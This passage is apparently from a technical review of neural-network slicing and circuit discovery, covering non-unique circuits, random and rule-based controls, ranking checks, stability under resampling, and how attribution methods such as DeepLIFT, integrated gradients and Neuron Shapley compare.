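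Alternatives can also exist inside a single group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and a model has to identify Simba on the way. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character, which often changed the model's answer to Simba. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them.

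The whole group changed the preferred answer on 10, 10 and 8 questions in the three models, respectively. For 3, 7 and 7 of these questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. When the right answer's logit led by less than 4, separate subsets worked on 13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the sample is small. But the pattern makes sense, because the neurons' effects were roughly additive, and many different combinations can reach a small total. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from judging success by whether the answer changes. A slice for a "truck" label that barely beat "bus"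 will be less unique than one for a confident "truck", even in the same network.

### Whether there has to be one right slice

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply to their results that an explanation only needs to be useful. If a slice lets an engineer predict or control the model's behaviour, it doesn't matter that another slice would work too. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants a smaller model for trucks can also use whichever slice works.

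The reply is weaker for other uses. An engineer who wants to know why the network called a particular photograph "truck" would be misled by {a, q}, and repairing a and q would not fix an error that came through b and p. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still allow prediction and control. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different goals. Anyone who presents a slice should therefore say whether it is meant to reproduce the behaviour or to identify how the network produced it.

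For the second goal, extra conditions can rule out some of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a theory in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify each omission by its causal effect. They also mention testing an explanation against many criteria instead of optimising one. Requiring the slice to match more of the original output also helps. When Chen and colleagues used a method that required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their combined connections, compared with 6% when the circuits only had to get the names right.

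The activation check is another such condition, and it makes {b, p} the only smallest slice in the four-neuron network. But no condition should force a unique answer where the network is redundant. If two active neurons each add 3 to the "truck" logit and the label needs only 2, either neuron alone preserves the label with its activation unchanged. Choosing one would be arbitrary, and the accurate answer is that the network used both.

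## Control slices, ranking checks and chance

When several slices can reproduce the same output, a good score for one of them may be unremarkable. To judge it, we need to compare it with the scores of other slices of the same size, including slices picked by trivial methods such as random selection.

### What a slice has to beat

The simplest control is to draw many random slices, run the keeping and removal tests on each, and compare their scores with those of the tested slice. Each random slice should match the tested slice's neuron count in every layer, not just its total. Suppose a network has one layer of 512 neurons and another of 16, and the tested slice keeps 51 neurons in the wide layer and 8 in the narrow one. If the experimenter drew 59 neurons at random from the two layers combined, the narrow layer would get fewer than two on average. The signal has to pass through that layer,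 so most of the random slices would fail, and the tested slice would beat them just by keeping enough neurons there.

Drawing the random slices only from active neurons also makes the comparison fairer, since dead neurons gave the critical decision paths an easy advantage.

Even then, random slices are easy to beat, so a slice should also outperform slices chosen by a simple rule. One rule picks the neurons with the largest activations, which needs only one run of the network. If that works as well as NNSlicer, the backward phase has added nothing. Another rule picks the neurons with the largest weights, for example by summing the absolute values of each neuron's outgoing weights. This rule gives the same slice for every input. If that slice works as well as the truck slice on a photograph of a truck, we probably learn little about trucks in particular from the truck slice.

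A slice meant for a whole class should also win these comparisons on images that the experimenter did not use to compute it.

One can also run the slicing method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Many ways of analysing neural networks, including causal ones, can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a slicing method finds an equally small slice with an equally good score in such a network, the score is no evidence that the original slice contains something the trained network learned.

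### Zeroing neurons a tenth at a time

Most slicing methods rank the neurons and then cut the ranking somewhere, so we can test the ranking separately from the cut. The experimenter zeroes the top tenth of the neurons, measures the accuracy, restores them, and repeats this with each following tenth. If the ranking is sound, zeroing each group should do less damage than zeroing the one before, as Xie and colleagues found with successive fifths of their paths.

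In *NeuSemSlice*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this check on VGG-16 with the ten-class CIFAR-10 images before designing their own slicing method. They tried five ways of scoring neurons. Three use only a neuron's activations, taking their mean over the images, their variance, or a combination of the two. The others are DeepLIFT, which assigns contributions backwards from the output, and Taylor, a score from pruning research that combines weights and gradients.

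They scored the neurons in two ways. In global slicing, they computed one ranking over the whole dataset. In category-wise slicing, they computed a separate ranking for each class, zeroed that class's neurons, and measured accuracy only on images of that class. The table gives the remaining accuracy, averaged over the ten classes for category-wise slicing.

| Neurons zeroed, by rank | Mean activation, global | DeepLIFT, global | Taylor, global | Mean activation, per class | DeepLIFT, per class | Taylor, per class |
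|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 42.85% | 25.78% | 41.29% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 11.80% |
| 10–20% | 65.45% | 36.83% | 47.94% | 0.07% | 8.48% | 27.94% |
| 20–30% | 60.32% | 35.49% | 60.13% | 1.25% | 21.49% | 48.24% |
| 30–40% | 69.15% | 65.94% | 64.67% | 31.39% | 59.12% | 53.90% |
| 40–50% | 65.34% | 63.84% | 72.05% | 55.45% | 80.79% | 62.64% |

With mean activation, the global ranking fails the check. Zeroing the third tenth does more damage than zeroing the second, and zeroing the fifth does more than zeroing the fourth. These reversals are about five and four percentage points, and Zhou and colleagues report no measure of spread, so they could be noise. The reversal for variance is harder to dismiss as noise, since accuracy falls from 69.53% when the fourth tenth is zeroed to 49.47% when the fifth is. All five per-class rankings are in the right order.

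A global ranking by activation might fail because it averages over classes. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on trucks and 0 on everything else, while another has an activation of 2 on every image. With ten equally common classes, the truck neuron's mean is 1, so it ranks below the other neuron, even though the network may be unable to recognise trucks without it. On truck images alone, the truck neuron ranks higher, with a mean of 10 compared with 2.

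Zhou and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that global slicing does not work for any of the five scores, because the global Taylor ranking is in the right order at every step. The accuracy levels in the two halves of the table are also not comparable. The per-class version leaves the evidence for the other nine classes in place, as Xie and colleagues did when they masked a path, so accuracy can easily reach 0%. In the global version, guessing gets 10%. The order of the rows is therefore better evidence than the gap between 42.85% and 0.00%.

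Mean activation is also a simple rule that a slicing method should beat. Here, zeroing its top tenth does about as much damage as zeroing DeepLIFT's, and its second and third tenths do far more damage than DeepLIFT's. DeepLIFT does better lower in the ranking, where zeroing its fifth tenth leaves 80.79% accuracy, compared with 55.45% for mean activation. So mean activation finds damaging neurons well but ranks many of them too low for a small slice to include.

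Zhou and colleagues did not zero randomly chosen tenths of the neurons, so we can't tell whether the fifth tenth by mean activation matters less than a random tenth. We also can't tell whether a ranking that passes the check orders neurons by importance below its first few groups.

### How many neurons a class needs

The averages also hide large differences between classes. These are the DeepLIFT results for the four classes that Zhou and colleagues report separately. Class 10 is trucks if they followed the dataset's usual order.

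| Neurons zeroed, by rank | Class 1 | Class 4 | Class 7 | Class 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10–20% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20–30% | 13.3% | 80.4% | 31.7% | 5.9% |
| 30–40% | 33.2% | 90.2% | 39.2% | 86.7% |
| 40–50% | 78.5% | 95.8% | 90.8% | 96.3% |

For class 4, only the top tenth of neurons does severe damage when removed. For class 10, the top three tenths do, and for classes 1 and 7, the top four tenths. A slice with 20% of the neurons would be larger than necessary for class 4 but leave out neurons needed for class 1. Zhou and colleagues also report that important neurons are often sparser in higher layers, so no single percentage suits every layer either.

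Their method, semantic slicing, therefore chooses the number of neurons separately for each layer and class. It adds neurons in order of score until the chosen neurons resemble the whole layer. To measure resemblance, it uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two sets of neurons treat the same images as alike:

1. Run a set of images of one class through the network.
2. Make a table M for the whole layer, in which the entry for images a and b is the sum, over the layer's neurons, of the activation on a times the activation on b.
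3. Make the same kind of table from only the chosen neurons.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two tables (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The result is 1 if the tables are proportional.
5. If the result is below a threshold Θ, add the next neurons in the ranking and repeat.

For example, a layer might have three neurons whose activations on two images are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The table for the whole layer has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). The first neuron alone gives rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and the similarity between the two tables is 20/22.3, or 0.898. Adding the second neuron raises it to 0.958. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore keep two neurons, and a threshold of 0.96 would keep all three. Zhou and colleagues use the same threshold for every layer and class, so the number of neurons kept can vary. Their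 slice for the whole dataset contains every neuron that is critical for at least one class.

The printed formula omits the centring that gives the measure its name, which subtracts whatever is the same for every image, though the code may include it. Suppose a layer has one neuron with an activation of 10 on both of two images and another with activations of 3 and 0. Without centring, the first neuron alone reaches a similarity of 0.999, enough to pass any threshold in the paper, although only the second neuron distinguishes the images. Even with centring, the rule measures how well the chosen neurons reproduce the layer's activations, and later layers may rely on a part of those activations that is too small to affect the similarity much.

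### What the kept neurons can do

To test the slices, Zhou and colleagues zeroed every neuron outside them and measured accuracy on test images. They did this for six combinations of network and dataset, training each network at least five times. They compared semantic slicing with global and category-wise slicing, using the same five scores, at various compression rates (the percentage of parameters removed).

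The slicing methods differed most at high compression. On AlexNet with CIFAR-10 and Taylor scores, semantic slicing kept 89.20% accuracy after removing half of the parameters, only 0.38 points below the full network. Global slicing kept 23.24% and category-wise slicing kept 11.55%, barely above guessing. At about the same compression on MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, semantic slicing kept 88.41%, global slicing 13.90% and category-wise slicing 36.25%.

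Other networks could be compressed less without losing much accuracy. The best slices of VGG-16 kept accuracy within two points of the original at about 10% compression, and the best slices of ResNet-101 lost 1.54 points at 10.56% compression. A VGG-19 trained on ten ImageNet classes lost 2.54 points at 24.67% compression.

Category-wise slicing passed the ranking check, but it did worse than global slicing on AlexNet. A correctly ordered ranking can still give a poor slice if the cutoff is in the wrong place. All three methods use the same scores, so the improvement from semantic slicing comes from deciding how many neurons to keep in each layer and for each class.

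This makes random slices with matching layer sizes an especially important control, but Zhou and colleagues don't report any. One fully connected layer holds 87.97% of AlexNet's parameters. Zeroing half of that layer's neurons removes about 44% of the network's parameters and leaves the other layers intact, whereas removing the same percentage from every layer damages all of them. The 89.20% may therefore depend more on how the cuts are distributed across layers than on which neurons are kept. If keeping a random half of that layer worked nearly as well, the Taylor scores would have contributed little to the result.

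Zhou and colleagues run significance tests on the area under each curve of accuracy against compression. Semantic slicing significantly outperformed global slicing in all six settings and category-wise slicing in five. Its advantage over these two methods is therefore unlikely to come from chance variation in training, but the tests don't show how random slices would have done.

The tested slice also merges the neurons for all ten classes. The test therefore shows that one part of the network can classify images from every class, but not that the truck neurons alone can produce "truck".

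### Size, minimality and the case for a curve

A larger slice usually gets a better faithfulness score, so the score depends on the size the experimenter chose. These invented scores show how misleading a score at a single size can be.

| Share of neurons kept | Method A | Method B | Random slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

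Method A is better for very small slices, and method B is better from 20% upwards. At 60%, both look excellent, but random slices do nearly as well. Reporting only one row could therefore make either method look better. The full curve, plotted with the random slices, also shows where extra neurons stop helping, which is a sensible place to set the slice size. An average over the curve, such as the area under it, is convenient for comparing methods but doesn't show that the better method changes with slice size.

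At the chosen size, one can ask whether the slice is minimal, meaning that every part of it is needed. Removing any neuron from a real slice will change the score a little, so the difficulty is deciding how much change counts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, decide this by comparing each connection with connections that the circuit presumably doesn't need:

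1. Remove one connection from the circuit and record the average change in its score.
2. Add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record that change. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times with different paths.
3. Check how often the real connection's removal changes the score more than a random one's does. If this happens significantly less than 90% of the time, call the real connection unnecessary.
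4. Correct for the number of connections tested. With 50 connections and a significance level of 0.05, each individual test has to reach 0.001.

They applied this to circuits from earlier research. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" was not minimal, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. About half of the connections could be removed from another GPT-2 circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The score of the "Mary" circuit sometimes rose as they removed more connections, because the circuit contains components that work against the right answer.

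Shi and colleagues list a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions as minimal in their main results, but their appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections mattered significantly more than random ones. They also note that the random connections had almost no effect in this tiny model, so a real connection could pass the test with a very small effect of its own.

### The chance that a random slice does as well

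Suppose that a slice has a faithfulness score of 0.8, and 12 of 1,000 random slices with the same layer sizes score at least 0.8. If the method had no skill, its slice would be like one more random draw, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,001 slices. The probability of finishing among the top 13 would be

p = (12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 13/1001, or about 0.013.

The 1 counts the slice itself. Without it, a slice that beat every random slice would get a p-value of 0, which no finite number of draws can justify. With 1,000 random slices the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, and with 100 it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

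The number of random draws matters when an experimenter tests many slices. If 100 images each have their own slice and the slicing method does no better than chance, about five slices will have p-values below 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 100 gives a stricter limit of 0.0005, which no slice can reach with fewer than 1,999 random draws. The computation is manageable because each random slice needs only one forward run per image and skips NNSlicer's slow backward phase.

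A p-value of 0.013 means that random slices rarely score as well as the slice being tested, not that the slice has a 98.7% chance of being right. A slice with a faithfulness score of 0.3 would get a very low p-value if random slices all scored about 0.05, but it would still miss most of the behaviour.

Shi and colleagues use a different calculation, drawing 100 random circuits and testing whether the real one is more faithful than at least 90% of all the random circuits they could have drawn. To pass at the 0.05 level, the real circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit that is better than exactly 90% of all random circuits would beat 90 or more of the sample about half the time. They build each random circuit from random paths between input and output so that it is connected, and they vary its size to make the test harder.

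The two GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a random circuit has to contain every essential connection to work well. If 20 connections are essential and each has a 90% chance of inclusion, all 20 will be present only 12% of the time. A small circuit chosen with moderate care can therefore beat much larger random ones. This is another reason to include controls chosen by a simple rule.

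In the removal version of the test, ablating the entire model oddly did less damage than ablating only the circuit, for the same two circuits. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not with zero ablation. Perhaps the components left intact were pushing the output towards the wrong answer, as the neurons outside the critical decision paths seemed to do. In such cases, a larger random control can be easier to beat than a small one, so beating it is weaker evidence.

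Shi and colleagues also tested whether each circuit matches the full model, meaning that either is equally likely to do better on a given input. All four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed. The "Mary" circuit did better than the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three on 10% or fewer. Only one, a circuit for repeating earlier text, passed a test of whether removing the circuit also removes all the model's information about the task. A circuit passes either test when there is no statistically significant difference or dependence, so a small sample makes passing easier. They did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

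### Whether another sample gives the same slice

Repeating the method on new inputs shows whether it selects neurons consistently, which complements using random slices to see what happens when the choice of neurons changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this consistency for edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the connection's activations on a normal and an altered prompt. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, on three simple language tasks.

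They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They found a circuit for each new dataset and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561. For two circuits with 100 connections each, that means about 72 in common. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which would mean about 89 in common in the same example.

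Part of the instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Gradient estimates of these effects were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. Choosing a fixed number of connections then turns small changes in the average effects into different circuits, and NNSlicer's threshold θ could do the same.

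The circuits also depended on the method's settings. On the year task in one Llama model, changing two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. On the "Mary" task, the circuits contained only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These circuits fail the keeping test, so their instability may be weak evidence of how much good circuits vary.

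A better score can reduce the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, modify a version of edge attribution patching that moves gradually from the altered prompt to the normal one. The older score multiplies the average gradient along the way by the total change in activation. The new score multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then adds the results. Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 4 in the second, while the gradient is 3 at the first step and 0 at the second. The older score is 4 × 1.5, or 6. The new score is 3 × 0 + 0 × 4, or 0, which is more accurate because the activation changed only when it had no influence. On four samples of 1,000 prompts, the new score gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as the old score's, with similar faithfulness.

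Prompt wording is a separate source of variation. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, and GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. These results don't contradict each other, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts and didn't paraphrase the grammar task. A slice computed from mixed templates may combine several mechanisms and match none of them, which is a reason to use a narrow slicing criterion.

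When a method deletes parts one at a time, the order of deletion can also affect the slice. Hadad and colleagues delete components in a fixed order and acknowledge that another order could give a different slice. Repeating the search in random orders would show how much of the slice depends on the order.

*CIRCUS* (2026) reports such variation as part of the result. It runs circuit discovery under many pruning settings, records how often each connection survives, and sorts the connections into a core, a contingent group and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes, and the experiments cover only models of one to two billion parameters on short factual prompts. Still, a slice that separates the neurons found in 95% of runs from those found in 40% is more informative than a single set.

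A slice can be stable and still be wrong, however. The neurons with the largest weights are the same for any sample of inputs, so a slice made of them would have a Jaccard index of 1 even if they had nothing to do with trucks.

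## Slicing compared with attribution and saliency methods

A slicer must score neurons before choosing among them, and most slicers take their scores from attribution, which uses a formula to divide a network's output among its parts. Researchers developed many of these formulas to find which pixels of an image led to its label. Applied to pixels, the formulas produce a saliency map, a grid the size of the image with one score per pixel. For a photograph of a truck, the high scores might cover the wheels.

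Neuron attribution scores units inside the network, such as a neuron that detects wheels, rather than parts of the input. Slicing also applies a cutoff to decide which neurons to include. An engineer can't tell from a saliency map which neurons to repair, or from a list of neuron scores how many of those neurons the output needs.

People often confuse saliency maps with neuron attribution because the same formula can produce both. The layers above a hidden layer form a smaller network whose inputs are that layer's neurons, so any formula that scores pixels can also score those neurons.

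### Three formulas

Let S be the output of interest, such as the "truck" logit, and let a be a neuron's activation. The gradient ∂S/∂a is the rate at which S changes when a changes slightly. The simplest of the three scores is

activation × gradient = a × ∂S/∂a.

This estimates how much S would fall under zero ablation, assuming the gradient stays constant as *a* goes to zero. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) similarly justifies its neuron scores as approximating the drop in the answer's probability. Replacing *a* with its difference from the average estimates the effect of mean ablation instead.

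The assumption fails when a neuron has saturated, meaning that increasing its activation further has no effect. Suppose S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1. When a is 2, the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though setting a to 0 would lower S from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over a path. It starts from a reference input x₀, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

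integrated gradients = (x − x₀) × average of ∂S/∂x along the line from x₀ to x.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at perhaps 10 to 50 points along the path. In the example, if we treat a as the input and start from 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the effect of zero ablation.

A hidden neuron's activation usually doesn't change at a steady rate as the input moves along the line. A version called conductance corrects for this by multiplying each step's gradient by that step's change in activation, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher's score for connections does. The correction may make little difference in language models, where *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that the corrected and uncorrected versions seem to agree strongly.

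DeepLIFT also starts from a reference but needs only one backward pass. It records how far each unit is from its reference value, written Δ, and gives each unit a multiplier:

- In a weighted sum, the multiplier from an input to the unit is the input's weight.
- In a ReLU, the multiplier is Δoutput / Δinput, the average slope between the reference and the actual value.
- Multipliers along a route through the network multiply, and those of different routes add up.

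A neuron's contribution is its multiplier to S times its Δ. In the saturated example, as a goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 0.5. The multiplier of a to S is also 0.5, so a's contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

In a network with a single ReLU layer, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients. In deeper networks the two methods can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes. DeepLIFT's scores also depend on the reference. In a ReLU network with no biases, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero reduces to input times gradient, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

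### How NNSlicer's scores differ

For the three-input unit in NNSlicer's worked example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores when average inputs are the reference, because the unit is a weighted sum and its gradients are constant.

| Input | Activation × gradient | DeepLIFT or integrated gradients | NNSlicer's local contribution | What NNSlicer passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
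| First | 6 | 4 | 20.4 | +1 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 5.1 | +1 |
| Third | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.51 | nothing |
| Total | 7.1 | 5.1 | 26.01 | 2 |

The activation × gradient scores add up to the unit's value, and the DeepLIFT scores add up to its change from the average. NNSlicer's local contributions add up to the square of that change, but the total in the last column is only the number of inputs that passed the threshold.

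DeepLIFT and NNSlicer score inputs differently because of a single operation. If C is the unit's own score, DeepLIFT in effect gives each input C / Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ, while NNSlicer gives it C × Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ. Dividing by Δy makes the inputs' scores add up to C. Multiplying by Δy gives each score the same sign but a different size, and the difference grows with each layer. DeepLIFT's contributions are all in units of the output, so it avoids the differences in scale that led Zhang and colleagues to keep only signs.

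NNSlicer avoids dividing by changes close to zero, which can make scores extremely large, and it prevents a single very large contribution from outweighing all the others.

But the user can no longer tell how much of the output a slice accounts for. DeepLIFT's scores show that the first two inputs account for 5 of the unit's change of 5.1, or 98%, but a total of 2 does not give this proportion. Trimming a slice can also remove the wrong neurons. Suppose that one neuron adds 6 to the "truck" logit through one route and another adds 0.5 through each of three routes. If all four routes survive their thresholds, NNSlicer gives the first neuron a score of 1 and the second a score of 3, so a user trimming the slice will discard the first, more important neuron.

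NNSlicer also loses information when contributions cancel. If a wheel detector raises the "truck" logit by 4 and a snow detector lowers it by 4, the logit stays at its average, so Δy is 0 and NNSlicer gives both neurons a score of 0. DeepLIFT gives them 4 and −4. An engineer asking why a snowy truck got only an average "truck" logit would want to see both contributions.

### A score plus a cutoff

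Several slicing methods select neurons by applying a threshold to an attribution score. Xie and colleagues' critical decision paths keep the neurons with the most layer-wise relevance, and one of Khakzar and colleagues' methods keeps those with the highest activation × gradient. Zhou and colleagues' semantic slicing can use DeepLIFT. In software testing, *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) calls a neuron "excitable" if its Shapley value, measured on changes in the model's loss, is above a threshold λ.

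Researchers who study language models use the same method but don't call the result a slice. They score every neuron, take the top k, and intervene on those to check that the behaviour changes. They have used it to look for neurons behind facts, social bias and particular languages. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) similarly look for neurons that represent a concept and switch them off to study hate speech and bias.

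A slice built this way inherits the flaws of its scores. If the score is activation × gradient, the slice will leave out the saturated neuron in the earlier example, and the keeping test will fail. If the score depends on a reference, the slice will depend on it too.

The scores also have to be combined before the cutoff, because a language model computes each neuron's activation once per token. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes each neuron's highest score over the tokens, and compares that choice with the mean and the norm. Suppose one neuron scores 10 on one of 20 tokens and 0 on the others, and another scores 1 on every token. A slice limited to one neuron would contain the first neuron if scores were combined by the maximum (10 to 1), and the second if they were combined by the mean (0.5 to 1).

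Scores that add up to the output can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods with this property, if they are also linear, can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near the input. In the saturated example, integrated gradients assigns a score of 1 to a, which correctly predicts the effect of zero ablation, but lowering a from 2 to 1.5 would not change the output. Activation × gradient correctly predicts the effect of the small change but not of the ablation. A threshold on either score therefore selects neurons by their effect under a particular kind of change, and the slice should be tested with the same kind.

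### Neuron Shapley

All three formulas score a neuron while its neighbours either behave roughly as they do in the original run or change together along a path. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) wanted a score that accounts for interactions between neurons, including those in different layers. They used the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a group's reward among its players.

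Using m(S) for the network's performance when only the neurons in S are intact, the Shapley value of neuron i is the average of

m(S with i) − m(S),

where S is the set of neurons that come before i in a random ordering, and the average covers all possible orderings. Ghorbani and Zou show that this is the only way of dividing up the performance that gives nothing to neurons that never matter, treats interchangeable neurons equally, and adds up correctly when the performance measure is a sum of others. They write of "zeroing out" filters (the neurons of a convolutional network), but they actually replace a filter's output with its average.

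Because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which neurons are added, it includes the effects of interactions but doesn't show which kind they are. In the max network from earlier, neuron a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. In the min network, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is also 0.5. The scores are identical even though one neuron suffices in the max network and both are needed in the min network.

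Even correct attribution scores can produce a bad slice when a cutoff decides which neurons to keep. If ten neurons carry the same signal and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 removes all ten and the signal is lost.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They computed the scores on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured accuracy on the other half:

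| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 by Shapley value | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | about chance |
| 20 chosen at random | no change |

Choosing filters by conductance instead of Shapley values meant removing about twice as many to bring accuracy down to chance. The gap was wider for single classes. Removing the 10 filters most specific to "carousel" left 20% accuracy on carousels when they were chosen by Shapley values, and 64% when they were chosen by conductance.

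The result is striking because the 30 filters are less than 0.2% of the network, but it comes from a removal test. Many of the top filters were in the early layers, which are narrow and which every class depends on. The first layer of Inception-v3 has only 32 filters, while 20 random filters will mostly come from the wide later layers. Random filters drawn in matching numbers from each layer would be a much stronger control.

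The 30 filters are also far from sufficient on their own, since removing a random tenth of the filters broke the network. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou therefore treat a filter's effect as zero whenever the rest of the network is too damaged to classify anything. As a result, the scores mostly measure what a filter adds when at least 90% of the others are in place. They help predict the effect of removing filters, but they are little help in judging a slice that keeps a fifth of the network.

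The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. An exact answer would need a run for every subset of 17,216 filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings. They cut the work about tenfold by stopping early in each ordering. They cut it roughly tenfold again by looking only for the top 100 filters and no longer sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside that group. The computation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

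Neuron Shapley reports a similar compute time for conductance, 19 hours, but that figure comes from calculating conductance one filter at a time. The version given earlier scores every filter in the same backward passes, so 50 steps on each of 100 images would take only about 5,000 passes. The paper gives a count of about 45 million forward passes for its own method.

### Randomising the weights

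A saliency map can look convincing for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces images very similar to some saliency maps. As a check, they proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and computing the map again at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

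Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through each ReLU, clearly failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Both gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label.

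Whether integrated gradients and input times gradient pass a randomisation test depends on whether the scoring ignores signs. For example, three pixels might have brightness 0, 1 and 9, with gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 before randomisation and −0.3, 0.5 and −0.6 after it. The products of brightness and gradient are then 0, −0.4 and 2.7 before, and 0, 0.5 and −5.4 after. Ignoring signs, the pixels have the same order both times, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs, the order is exactly reversed and the correlation is −1. The size of each product depends mostly on the pixel's brightness, and the network's gradients affect little more than its sign.

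Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern on real images. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the correlation ignoring signs stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. There is still no settled way to score how similar the maps are. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some metrics separated the trained and random networks when the maps looked very similar by eye, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported higher similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation on the same maps.

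*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, that the task can confound the check. If a picture contains one obvious object, a good map and an uninformative one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the check, highlighting whichever object the network was trained to name. The researchers still accept that an explanation should depend on the model.

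To apply the check to a slice, one would randomise the weights, slice again and measure the overlap between the two slices, for instance with the Jaccard index. But randomising the whole network makes the check nearly useless. A pixel is still the same pixel after the weights change, whereas neuron 17 of a re-initialised layer is unrelated to the old neuron 17, so the overlap will be close to chance for almost any method, even one that picks the most active neurons.

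A more informative version works as follows:

1. Randomise only the upper layers, and leave the lower ones as they are.
2. Recompute anything the slicer needs, such as NNSlicer's average activations.
3. Slice again, keeping the same number of neurons in each layer as before.
4. Compare the two slices in the lower layers only.

If only the upper layers' weights change, the lower layers' activations stay the same, but the network uses them differently. A rule that picks the most active neurons gives an identical slice of the lower layers, with a Jaccard index of 1, so it fails to reflect the change. A method that traces contributions back from the output should give a different slice.

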